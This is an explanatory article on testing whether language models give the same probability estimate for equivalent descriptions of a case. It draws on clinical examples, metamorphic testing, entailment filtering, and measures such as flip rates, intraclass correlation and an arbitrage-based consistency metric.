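# Consistency of language model probability estimates across equivalent descriptions of a case

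## Equivalent descriptions and why the estimate should not change

People now ask large language models for probabilities as well as text. A hospital might want the chance that a patient will deteriorate, or an analyst the chance that a ceasefire will hold. The model receives a case description, the text that sets out the facts, and returns a number. Many different descriptions can give the same facts. For example, a nurse and a doctor who agree about a patient can still record the case in different words and in a different order.

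Take an invented patient and the question of whether she will need intensive care within two days. Here are two notes about her.

> A 71-year-old woman has had a fever and a cough for two days. Her temperature is 38.6 °C, her heart rate is 112 beats per minute and her blood pressure is 98/60. She takes metformin for type 2 diabetes.

> Type 2 diabetic on metformin, female, aged 71. BP 98/60, pulse 112, temp 38.6 °C. Two-day history of cough and fever.

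Suppose a model answers 22% to the first note and 35% to the second, though nothing about the woman has changed. If the hospital moves patients to closer observation above 30%, her care depends on who typed the note. How much do language models' estimates vary in this way, and how does that harm the people who act on them?

### Probabilities belong to events

In probability theory, the wording of a case does not affect its probability. A conditional probability P(E | I) depends on an event E (she needs intensive care within two days) and a body of information I (her age, her readings, her medication). Both notes express the same E and the same I, so the probability is the same for both. Logicians call a rule extensional when it depends only on what its terms refer to. Probability is extensional, so different descriptions of the same event must get the same value. Psychologists call this requirement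 description invariance, or just invariance. A model that turns a text d into an estimate f(d) meets it if f(d₁) = f(d₂) whenever d₁ and d₂ state the same facts and ask about the same outcome.

Invariance requires each doctor to give the same estimate for both notes, but it does not determine what that estimate should be. Two doctors with different experience may reasonably arrive at 20% and 30%.

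*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes invariance as so basic that theories of choice tended to assume it without stating it. For decisions, invariance means that if a person would, on reflection, recognise two descriptions as the same problem, both should lead to the same choice. People often violate this principle. In one experiment, respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that of 100 surgery patients, 90 live through the post-operative period and 34 are alive after five years, while all 100 radiation patients live through treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Others read the same figures as deaths. In the first group 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible to the change in wording than clinic patients.

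Tversky and Derek Koehler later built a theory of probability judgment around such failures. According to *Support Theory* (1994), different descriptions of one event can produce different judgments because people judge the descriptions. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the central formula. Each description A has a support s(A), the strength of the evidence a person sees for it, and the judged probability of A against an alternative B is

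P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Support can grow when a description lists its parts. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" cover the same deaths, but the longer phrase may bring more to mind. Suppose "homicide" has a support of 3 and the alternative has 7, so the judged probability is 30%. If the longer phrase has a support of 4, the judged probability rises to 4/11, or about 36%.

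Doctors show the effect too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list with three more diagnoses added. "None of the above" averaged 50% in the short list, while the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" totaled 69% in the long list. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one. In another experiment, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four prognoses that together covered every length of survival. The four averages summed to 164%.

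The doctors may have been reasonable, because a question that names appendicitis hints that it is worth considering, and the two lists may therefore have carried different information. Redelmeier and colleagues grant that this may contribute, but the Tel Aviv physicians knew that colleagues were judging the other prognoses. And when medical students judged only two outcomes, surviving or dying in hospital, the average estimates summed to 99%, which is hard to explain if asking about an outcome is enough to raise its estimate.

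The objection has more force for language models because wording can be evidence. Departments with sicker patients might use clipped shorthand more often, and a model could learn that association from its training text. Whether the resulting difference in estimates is a mistake depends on whether the user wanted style to count, and a hospital comparing patients almost certainly would not.

Costello and Watts offer a rival account of the human results in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), in which descriptions matter much less. They argue that people follow the rules of probability and that random error in recall produces the odd sums. If a person estimates a probability by counting remembered cases, and miscounts each one with chance d, the average estimate for an event of probability p is (1 − 2d)p + d, which is closer to 50% than p is. For n exclusive outcomes that cover all the possibilities,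 the averages then sum to 1 + (n − 2)d, which is exactly 100% for two outcomes and more for any larger number. Random error alone can therefore look like a systematic bias. In this simple form, the account does not fit the heart attack case. A sum of 164% over four outcomes requires d = 32%, and then no average could fall below 32%, but the physicians put death in hospital at 14%.

### Getting a probability out of a model

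A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness.

Most users ask the model for a probability and read the number it writes. A researcher who can see the token probabilities can instead ask a yes-or-no question and read the probability of "Yes" at the point where the answer goes, rescaled so that "Yes" and "No" add up to 100%. If "Yes" has 0.18 and "No" has 0.62, the estimate is 0.18/0.80, or 22.5%. The third method is to ask the yes-or-no question many times in fresh sessions and count the "yes" answers. Five in 20 runs give an estimate of 25%.

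These methods can disagree even when the case description stays the same, for several reasons.

A stated number is sampled text, so when a model writes "95%", the reader doesn't see the probabilities of the digits that could have appeared instead (*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, 2026). Models also favour round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined the most likely tokens when two models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and found that multiples of five held 92.4% of those tokens' probability in LLaMA-4-Maverick and 94.1% in Qwen3-235B. Stated estimates therefore tend to move in jumps, so a small difference between two wordings may disappear in rounding or appear as a full five points.

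Token probabilities depend on everything that comes before the answer, including instructions unrelated to the case. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, using five open models and four question sets. After a bare question, the answers had an average token score of 0.149. The same answers averaged 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability. These were free-form answers, where probability is split among many possible phrasings, so a yes-or-no question might well show a smaller swing.

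Reasoning makes the gap wider. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) had two models predict whether 3,228 intensive care patients would die in hospital. When the models answered immediately, the probability of the favoured outcome was spread between 50% and 100%. When the model gpt-oss-120b wrote out its reasoning first, that probability never fell below 0.9998 for any patient. The reasoning often ended in a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, which the answer token merely repeated. But separate runs could reach opposite verdicts. From ten runs on one patient, the paper shows one that cites only signs of decline and predicts death, and another that cites only signs of recovery and predicts survival. Each run looks nearly certain on its own, so the uncertainty appears only in how often the runs reach each verdict.

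So an experiment on consistency has to say which kind of probability it used. It also has to say what it varied, and three basic tests differ on exactly that point:

- **Resampling** sends the model exactly the same text again in a fresh session. The spread of the answers is the resampling noise.
- **Rewording** changes the language of the case and keeps the facts. The wording effect is the difference between the average estimates for two equivalent wordings, beyond what resampling noise would produce.
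- **Reordering** keeps the sentences and moves them around. Any change that comes only from the new order is an order effect.

The two notes about the 71-year-old woman differ in both wording and order, so a 13-point gap between their estimates could come from either. With only one answer to each note, the gap could also be noise.

### Calibration and the Brier score

To check estimates against what happened, which none of those tests does, researchers mostly use two measures. A model is well calibrated if events to which it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. A common summary is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort the estimates into bins, take the gap between the average estimate and the actual frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of estimates in its bin.

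The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. For two forecasts:

80% for an event that happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04  
30% for an event that does not happen: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

The score is the average, 0.065. Answering 50% every time always scores 0.25.

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared the calibration of different ways of getting a probability, using multiple-choice questions and 23 variants of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Token probabilities were the best calibrated and stated percentages the worst, with the frequency over ten runs in between. This ranking probably doesn't hold in general. In their smaller check without answer options, token probabilities did worse than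 verbal phrases such as "probably" converted to numbers. Kim and Kang found that changing the text before the answer reversed which of token and stated confidence did better in 8 of their 20 combinations of model and question set.

### Consistent and wrong, inconsistent and right on average

Imagine a large group of patients who resemble the woman in the two notes, of whom 20% go on to need intensive care. Half have a note in the first style and half in the second, and the style has nothing to do with the outcome. Three models could behave like this:

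| Model | Estimate, first style | Estimate, second style | Average estimate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.2500 |
| Right on average, inconsistent | 5% | 35% | 20% | 0.1825 |
| Right and consistent | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.1600 |

The model that always answers 50% passes every test of resampling, rewording and reordering, but it has the worst score. The inconsistent model is right on average and scores better, but using its estimates with a 30% threshold would place half of these patients under closer observation because of the style of their notes.

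A model that always answers 50% would fail other checks, since its estimates for three mutually exclusive outcomes would add up to 150%. A model that passes those checks can still be wrong. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, give the example of judging a fair coin to have a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails, which breaks no rule of probability.

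Models have given nearly constant estimates for real patients. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, asked two older models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, whether each of 660 hospital patients had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. The true rates were 43%, 16% and 11%, but the token probabilities always fell between 0.323 and 0.337. Estimates this steady would almost certainly pass a rewording test, yet they separated patients with each condition from those without it no better than chance.

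For the intensive care predictions in *TRIAGE*, the share of ten gpt-oss-120b runs that predicted death had a Brier score of 0.211. In the full dataset 13.2% of patients died, so giving every patient a 13.2% risk would score about 0.115. This constant estimate is perfectly consistent and has a much better Brier score, but it can't help decide whom to see first. The model's shares give some help with that decision, because a patient who died ranked above one who survived about 76% of the time.

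Newer models can also be consistent without being accurate. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of simulated risk estimates and had them choose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was. GPT-5.4 chose the same phrases in every repetition, for a perfect consistency score of 1.0. A second score, also with a maximum of 1, measured whether models chose stronger phrases for higher values. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, because it used the same few middling certainty phrases whatever the data. Using a measure of certainty based on variance raised the 0.37 to 0.57, but consistency was perfect either way. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), which tested how models interpret such phrases, also found that self-consistency and calibration were only loosely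 related.

A system can perform very well and still give different estimates for equivalent descriptions. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human, on 200,000 artificial positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board does not change the value of the position. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), the engine's evaluation shifted by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions, and by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%.

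Invariance is worth testing because the test doesn't require knowing outcomes. Fluri and colleagues use rules for how outputs must relate when inputs relate in a known way, which software testers call metamorphic relations. If a model breaks such a rule, at least one of its answers is wrong, although the test doesn't show which. The 22% and the 35% cannot both be the right estimate from the same facts, and a hospital can know that before anyone finds out whether the woman needs intensive care. This argument requires that the two notes state the same facts.

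## Writing equivalent versions of a case and checking them

The two notes about the 71-year-old woman state nearly the same facts, but one gives her heart rate and the other her pulse. In atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, some beats are too weak to feel at the wrist, so the pulse can be lower than the heart rate. For most patients the two numbers match, and a doctor would probably accept the notes as equivalent. But differences this small are easy to miss when a program writes thousands of versions.

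### Testing without a right answer

Software testers had a similar problem long before language models. To test a program, they run it on an input and compare the output with the right answer. They call the source of the right answer an oracle. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues define the oracle problem as a situation where no oracle exists or using one takes too many resources. Probabilities are a hard case because even if the woman does go to intensive care, that doesn't show whether 22% or 35% was the right estimate.

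Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to find faults in a program without knowing the correct output. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. The tester swaps the endpoints and runs the program again. If the two distances differ, the program has a fault.

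Another of their examples resembles a reordering test. Swapping two equations in a set of simultaneous equations does not change the solution, so it should not change a program's answer. The swap can expose a bug because the standard method, Gaussian elimination, works through the equations one by one, and a faulty program may take a different path after the swap.

### One test from start to finish

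Both rules are metamorphic relations. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a relation as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Each test specifies how a model's outputs must be related when its inputs are related in a certain way. For invariance, the inputs d₁ and d₂ are equivalent descriptions of a case, and the outputs must satisfy |f(d₁) − f(d₂)| ≤ ε, where f(d) is the model's probability estimate for description d and ε is a small tolerance. Without a tolerance, a model that rounds to multiples of five could fail because a tiny difference moved its answer to the next multiple. If ε is 5 percentage points, estimates of 22% and 35% fail the test because they differ by 13 points.

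Other relations specify the direction in which an estimate should change. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* uses f(φ(x)) ≥ f(x) − ε, where f(x) is the predicted risk for patient x and φ is a change to the patient's data, such as adding ten years to their age. The predicted risk may not fall by more than ε after the change.

The age rule in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) depends on the medical assumption that being older never makes a patient safer, which may not hold for every condition. Invariance needs no such assumption. Other rules relate the answers to different questions, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

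*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, divides a metamorphic test into four steps. The tester chooses a source input, transforms it into a follow-up input, runs the system on both, and checks whether the outputs satisfy the expected relation.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *LLMORPH*, describe a tool that automates these steps, and they give a real failure by GPT-4o:

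1. The source input states that a glacier forms in an area called a cirque, and asks which geological features glaciers form. The prompt tells the model to use only this information and to write "unknown" if it cannot answer.
2. The tool adds random spaces to the text, which should not change the answer.
3. GPT-4o answers "unknown" to the original and "cirque" to the version with extra spaces.
4. The answers differ, so the tool reports a violation.

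Cho and colleagues consider "unknown" correct because the text doesn't state that glaciers make cirques. Glaciers do carve them, so a geologist might prefer the other answer, but the test detects the inconsistency whichever answer is correct.

### Failures and false alarms

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers for relations for language tasks and collected 191 from 44 of them. Most require the outputs to be equivalent. They built 36 of the 191 into LLMORPH and ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, which are now old models. The tasks were answering questions about a text, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relationship between two people or things.

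On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, at 21%. The rate was 17% for paraphrases, 14% for shuffled sentences and 11% for an added irrelevant sentence. Across individual relations, the rate ranged from almost zero to 80%.

Many of these violations were false alarms. The researchers checked more than 900 by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. They sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation, so 62% is not the share among all violations. The false alarm rate varied from 0% to 70% between combinations. Some false alarms came from comparing free-form answers. For example, the program counted "son" and "successor" as different, although both correctly describe Charles II's relation to Charles I. Probability estimates avoid this problem because a program can subtract one number from another.

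The most common cause was that the transformation had changed the input too much or too little, which would affect probability estimates too. In one case, a transformation that introduces spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul", so a question about the capital of Chile no longer made sense.

Repeating a test does not remove false alarms caused by a bad transformation. Cho and colleagues reran about 99,000 failed tests nine more times, and 28% failed in all ten runs. Among the violations they checked by hand, 21% of the real faults failed every time, compared with 46% of these false alarms. This makes sense, because a model that responds correctly to a changed meaning will keep giving a different answer. Repetition helps to rule out resampling noise, but someone still has to check that the texts are equivalent.

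### Why similar texts can have opposite meanings

A common automatic check turns each of the two texts into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how closely the embeddings point in the same direction. This measure, called cosine similarity, is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

A crude version that only counts words shows how a contradiction can score far higher than a paraphrase. "Patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" share three of their four words, so their cosine similarity is 0.75. "Patient has chest pain" and "she reports pain in her thorax" share only "pain", so theirs is about 0.20. In a note of 100 different words, replacing "has" with "denies" would leave the similarity at 0.99.

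Modern embeddings capture much more than shared words and would treat "chest" and "thorax" as related. But they mostly reflect a text's topic, and both sentences about the patient are about chest pain. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to argue that similarity scores are a poor check on clinical text, and gives severity and timing as other weak points. Replacing "mild" with "severe" changes only one word, but it can change where a patient is sent for care.

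An alternative is to check for entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Researchers have trained models to estimate the probability that a pair of texts is an entailment, a contradiction or neutral. Such a model should classify "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" as a contradiction.

The entailment check has to run in both directions. "Severe chest pain for two days" entails "chest pain", so a one-way check would accept a rewrite that dropped the severity and the duration. The reverse check would reject it, because "chest pain" does not entail "severe chest pain for two days". Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, therefore score each pair by the lower of its two entailment probabilities.

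Filtering can greatly change a study's result. In one of Chen and Besenk's tests, deleting an influential word from film reviews changed a small model's verdict in 17.57% of cases. After they removed versions that failed the entailment check or a separate check for natural language, only 1.71% counted as failures. The true figure is probably higher, because the entailment check also rejects good versions. Human raters found that 179 of the 189 versions it accepted kept the original category, but so did 66 of the 108 it rejected.

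A rewrite can also keep a case's category while changing its facts. Chen and Besenk's examples include changing "superb" acting to "good", which scored 0.74, and a "boring" film to a "plain" one, which scored 0.81, both well above their threshold of 0.08. Such changes may be acceptable when a model only sorts reviews into positive and negative, but changing "severe" pain to "moderate" pain could reasonably alter a probability.

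### A clinical pipeline

Alkaeed and colleagues set a much stricter threshold and added two more layers of checking. They started with 200 multiple-choice questions, half from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and half from DiagnosisQA. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote each question in ten ways:

- expanding abbreviations
- introducing abbreviations
- replacing clinical terms with everyday ones
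- replacing everyday terms with clinical ones
- reordering the syntax
- switching from active to passive voice
- reframing the question
- changing the documentation style
- changing the format
- trimming redundant words

The instructions told the model not to change numbers, units, negation, timing, side of the body, severity, medication or dose, and to leave a question alone if it couldn't rewrite it safely. But a program requested a new version, up to three times, whenever the result matched the original or was too close to an earlier version. Some questions may therefore have received a riskier rewrite than the model first offered.

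Next, three entailment models, one of them trained on clinical notes, compared each version with its original. To pass, a version needed at least two of the models to give it both a probability of entailment of at least 0.85 in each direction and a low probability of contradiction. Alkaeed and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.70 to 0.90 and chose 0.85 because the number of versions that language models judged equivalent levelled off at that value.

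Two language models, GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3, then judged whether each remaining version kept the exact clinical meaning. A licensed clinician reviewed the same versions without seeing the models' judgments, and later rechecked those the models had rejected.

| Stage | Versions accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini writes ten versions of each question | 2,000 |
| Entailment check | 1,776 |
| Language model judges | 1,753 |
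| Clinician's final decision | 1,761 |

The judges rejected 23 versions, and the clinician reinstated eight of them. The totals imply that the judges had also rejected all 15 versions that the clinician rejected, so the final set would have been the same if the clinician had reviewed only the judges' 23 rejections. Because the full review took three weeks, this could save a lot of work.

The clinician accepted more than 99% of the versions that had passed the entailment check, which strongly supports the filter. But the clinician didn't review the 224 versions that failed, so we don't know how many of them were also acceptable. If the filter tends to reject rewrites that change the wording more, the remaining versions will vary less than real notes do, and models will look more stable than they are. Alkaeed and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on a single clinician, and they plan to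 compare their versions with paraphrases written by people.

### When wording is evidence

Even when two notes state the same facts, differences in wording can be evidence. Order can be too, because it may reflect what the writer thought important. A nurse who mentions confusion before the cough may have seen something worrying that she or he left out of the note. An ideal reasoner would take such clues into account and might give slightly different estimates for the two notes. Zheng and colleagues similarly note that subtle differences between paraphrases can change the right response, so a test that sets too strict a relation between responses produces false alarms, while one that sets too weak a relation misses real faults.

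An estimate of 22% corresponds to odds of 22/78, or 0.28, and 35% to odds of 35/65, or 0.54. By Bayes' rule, the change in style justifies moving from 22% to 35% only if the odds that a note is clipped are about 1.9 times as high for patients who go on to need intensive care as for patients with the same recorded facts who do not. This would hold if, for example, 60% of the first group and 44% of the second had clipped notes.

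That is possible if nurses write more hurriedly when a patient looks ill. But the pattern would have to hold at this hospital, among patients whose temperature, heart rate and blood pressure are already in the note. If a model learned the association from other hospitals' records, those records are weak evidence that it holds here.

Testers can have a program write both versions and pick one at random. The style S then carries no information about the patient, so P(E | I, S) = P(E | I). But a model that receives one note without being told how it was written could still be right to treat the style as a clue, since a hurried nurse might have written it. The prompt therefore has to explain how the notes were produced, for example that a clerk typed every note from the same form and a computer shuffled the findings. An ideal reasoner who believed this would give both versions the same estimate.

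The reply works well for order and layout, as long as shuffling doesn't disturb the sequence of events or separate a word like "it" from what it refers to. It works less well for word choice. "Denies chest pain" means that the patient answered a question, while "no chest pain" leaves open where the information came from. A statement about a clerk doesn't remove this factual difference.

A model might also ignore the explanation or treat it as possibly false. The second response could excuse some change in the model's estimate, but the change would still be a problem for a hospital that wants its notes treated alike. The objection has little force for the exam questions used by Alkaeed and colleagues, because each question has one correct answer regardless of its style.

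A tester could measure how much the objection matters for probabilities by running every pair of notes with and without the explanation. Both notes in a pair would need the same explanation, since added text can itself shift estimates. If the average gap fell from 13 points to 4, the model had probably been treating style as a clue. If the gap stayed at 13, reasonable use of that clue would not explain it well.

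## Measuring how far estimates differ

The estimates for the two notes about the 71-year-old woman can be compared directly, and they differ by 13 points. But a study with hundreds of cases, ten versions of each and several runs of every version produces thousands of estimates, which researchers have to reduce to a few numbers. Each of the usual measures leaves out something that another includes.

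### Gaps, standard deviations and flips

The simplest measure is the largest gap between the estimates for any two versions of a case. A hospital might want this number, since it describes how much a patient's estimate could depend on the wording of the note. But this gap tends to grow with the number of versions, because each new version is another chance for an extreme estimate. If a model's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the largest gap averages 5.6 points with two versions, 11.6 with five, 15.4 with ten and 18.7 with twenty. So it makes sense to compare largest gaps only between studies with the same number of versions.

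The standard deviation, the typical distance of the estimates from their average, does not keep growing in this way. But very different patterns can have the same standard deviation. Suppose two models each read ten equivalent notes about the woman:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 20% nine times, 50% once | 11% five times, 29% five times |
| Standard deviation | 9.5 points | 9.5 points |
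| Largest gap | 30 points | 18 points |
| Notes above the 30% threshold | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Model Y's estimates vary widely from note to note, but the differences never change the woman's care. Model X's estimates are steady across nine notes, and its estimate for the tenth differs enough to move her to closer observation.

The flip rate counts such changes. Alkaeed and colleagues compute it as the share of versions whose answer differs from the answer to the original text. It ignores the size of the change. With a 30% threshold, a move from 29% to 31% is a flip, but a move from 31% to 90% is not. The rate also depends on which text is the original. If Model X's original note is one of those at 20%, one of the other nine versions flips (11%). If the original is the note at 50%, all nine flip (100%).

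Comparing every version with every other version avoids this problem. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) uses the probability that a model gets two paraphrases of a problem both right or both wrong. If the model is right on a share θ of a problem's paraphrases, that probability is θ² + (1 − θ)², and the model's score is the average over all problems. A model with 80% accuracy scores 1 if it gets every paraphrase right for 80% of the problems and every paraphrase wrong for the rest, but 0.68 if it gets 80% of the paraphrases right for every problem. The formula also works without right answers if θ is the share of versions for which the model's estimate is above a decision threshold. Model X then scores 0.82 and Model Y scores 1.

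Alkaeed and colleagues also measure confidence variation, the average change in the probability of the model's preferred answer between the original and each version. This measure can miss a reversal in the preferred answer. If a model gives "yes" 60% for the original note and "no" 60% for another version, its confidence has not changed, but its estimate for "yes" has fallen from 60% to 40%. When comparing probability estimates, it is safer to track the probability of the same outcome across all versions.

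Their third measure, worst-case instability, is the share of cases in which at least one version changes whether the answer is correct. It applies only to cases with a known correct answer and, like the largest gap, rises with the number of versions. It can be much higher than the flip rate. In their 2026 tests of 16 small open models on medical questions, flip rates ranged from 7% to 17% and worst-case instability from 15% to 37%.

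Comparing the two measures helps show how flips are distributed across questions. On the DiagnosisQA questions, Llama 3.1 8B had a flip rate of 7% and a worst-case instability of 20%. Each question had about nine versions, so if flips were equally likely on every question, about 47% of questions would have had at least one. Part of the gap between 47% and 20% arises because worst-case instability doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another. But the model answered 80% of the original questions correctly, so most flips probably affected correctness. The flips must therefore have been concentrated in a minority of questions, which would be useful to know before deciding which cases a doctor should check.

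### Why varied cases make a model look consistent

Another common measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between cases. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the formula is

intraclass correlation = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance within cases).

A value of 1 means all versions of a case get the same estimate. Medical researchers have used this measure for decades to check instruments. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain*, for instance, calls values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.9 excellent. It also notes that the coefficient can rise because measurement error falls or because participants differ more, for example in age.

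If a model's estimates for equivalent notes have a standard deviation of 5 points, the variance within cases is 25. In an emergency department that treats both sprained ankles and septic shock, the true differences between patients might have a standard deviation of 20 points, which gives an intraclass correlation of 400/425, or 0.94. On a ward where patients are much more alike, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation is only 25/50, or 0.50, even though the model is equally inconsistent in both places.

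The standard error of measurement expresses the error in points. *Three dimensional evaluation of posture in standing with the PosturePrint* gives its formula as the standard deviation of all scores times √(1 − intraclass correlation), and calls it an absolute index, whereas the correlation is relative. Here it is 5 points for both the emergency department and the ward. Anyone who reports an intraclass correlation should therefore also give the error in points.

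### Betting against a model's own estimates

All the measures in percentage points give the same result for a move from 50% to 60% as for a move from 1% to 11%, though for many purposes these are very different errors. An insurer that prices a policy at the model's estimate would charge a fifth more in the first case and eleven times as much in the second.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that reflects this difference. It treats a model's probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculates how much profit a trader could guarantee. If one price for an event is 50% and another is 60%, the trader can buy at the lower price, sell at the higher one and profit whatever happens. With fixed prices, the trader could repeat this forever, so any gap would allow unlimited profit. The paper therefore uses a market in which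 prices move as people trade.

In this market, a trader who moves a price from p to r earns log r − log p dollars if the event happens, and log(1 − r) − log(1 − p) dollars if it does not. These are natural logarithms, and a negative result is a loss. Suppose a model gives p and q for two equivalent questions, and the trader moves both prices to r. The total profit is

2 log r − log p − log q if the event happens, and  
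2 log(1 − r) − log(1 − p) − log(1 − q) if it does not.

Raising r increases the profit if the event happens and reduces it if the event does not. The guaranteed profit is the smaller of the two amounts, so it is largest where they are equal. Setting them equal gives

r / (1 − r) = √(pq) / √((1 − p)(1 − q)),

and therefore

r = √(pq) / (√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))).

Putting this r into either line gives the arbitrage metric:

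V = −2 log(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))).

When p = q, the sum in the brackets is 1 and the profit is zero. For the two ten-point gaps:

50% and 60%: √0.30 + √0.20 = 0.54772 + 0.44721 = 0.99493, so V ≈ 0.010  
1% and 11%: √0.0011 + √0.8811 = 0.03317 + 0.93867 = 0.97184, so V ≈ 0.057

The trader is guaranteed to make about one cent from the gap in the middle of the scale and nearly six cents from the gap near its end.

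Paleka and colleagues count a pair of estimates as inconsistent if V is at least 0.01. They chose this threshold to match a forecaster who gives the two main American parties a 50% and a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, for a total of 110%. They acknowledge that they had to set a cutoff somewhere. Under this threshold, two estimates near 50% can differ by almost ten points and still pass, while estimates of 1% and 4% fail. That would suit an insurer, but a hospital that acts only when a patient's risk reaches 30% has little reason to care whether the risk is 1% or 4%.

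Their alternative, the frequentist metric, starts from a forecaster who simulates the future n times and reports how often the event happens. Even a perfect simulator would give slightly different answers each time, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The metric compares the gap with this kind of variation:

v = |p − q| / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001).

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both estimates are 0% or 100%. Paleka and colleagues set n to 400 and allow 2.58 standard deviations, the usual limit for a 99% test. The pass mark is then 2.58/√400, or 0.129. The two metrics mostly agree, because the researchers chose the settings for that purpose:

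| Estimates | Gap | V (fails at 0.01) | v (fails above 0.129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 10 points | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| 1% and 11% | 10 points | 0.057 | 0.303 |
| 1% and 4% | 3 points | 0.010 | 0.135 |
| 22% and 35% (the two notes) | 13 points | 0.021 | 0.206 |

For n wordings with estimates p₁ to pₙ, the arbitrage metric becomes

V = −n log((p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) + ((1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ))^(1/n)).

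The trader's best price is then the average of the estimates on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes log(p/(1 − p)). This version of V also grows with the number of wordings, n. Four estimates of 50%, 60%, 50% and 60% give twice the V of a single pair of 50% and 60%, so a study should divide V by n before comparing cases with different numbers of wordings.

Despite its name, the frequentist metric doesn't use the noise of the model under test. The 400 simulations only set how strict the test is, and Paleka and colleagues leave measuring each forecaster's real noise to later work. Neither metric therefore distinguishes a gap caused by the wording from one that would have appeared if the model were given the same text twice.

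### Why one answer per wording is not enough

Suppose researchers ask a model about one patient three times in wording A and three times in wording B:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 10% | 12% | 14% | 12% | 4 |
| Wording B | 18% | 20% | 22% | 20% | 4 |

With only one run of each wording, the estimates might have been 14% and 18%, a gap of 4 points, or 10% and 22%, a gap of 12. The arbitrage metric would be 0.003 for the smaller gap and 0.028 for the larger, so the same model would pass or fail by chance.

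With three runs, they can separate the two sources. The resampling variance is 4, the average variance within a wording. The two averages, 12% and 20%, lie 4 points either side of 16%, so their variance is (16 + 16)/(2 − 1) = 32. Some of this is noise too, because an average of three noisy answers is still slightly noisy, with a variance of 4/3. Subtracting it leaves the variance component for wording:

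32 − 4/3 = 30.7.

The standard deviation is 5.5 points for wording and 2 points for resampling. Wording accounts for 30.7/34.7, or 88%, of the variance of a single answer. When the true wording effect is small, the subtraction can give a negative number, which researchers normally report as zero.

The wording effect is 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.5 to 12.5. So six answers are enough to show that wordings A and B differ. They provide very little evidence about how much wordings differ in general, because A and B are only two of many ways to write the note.

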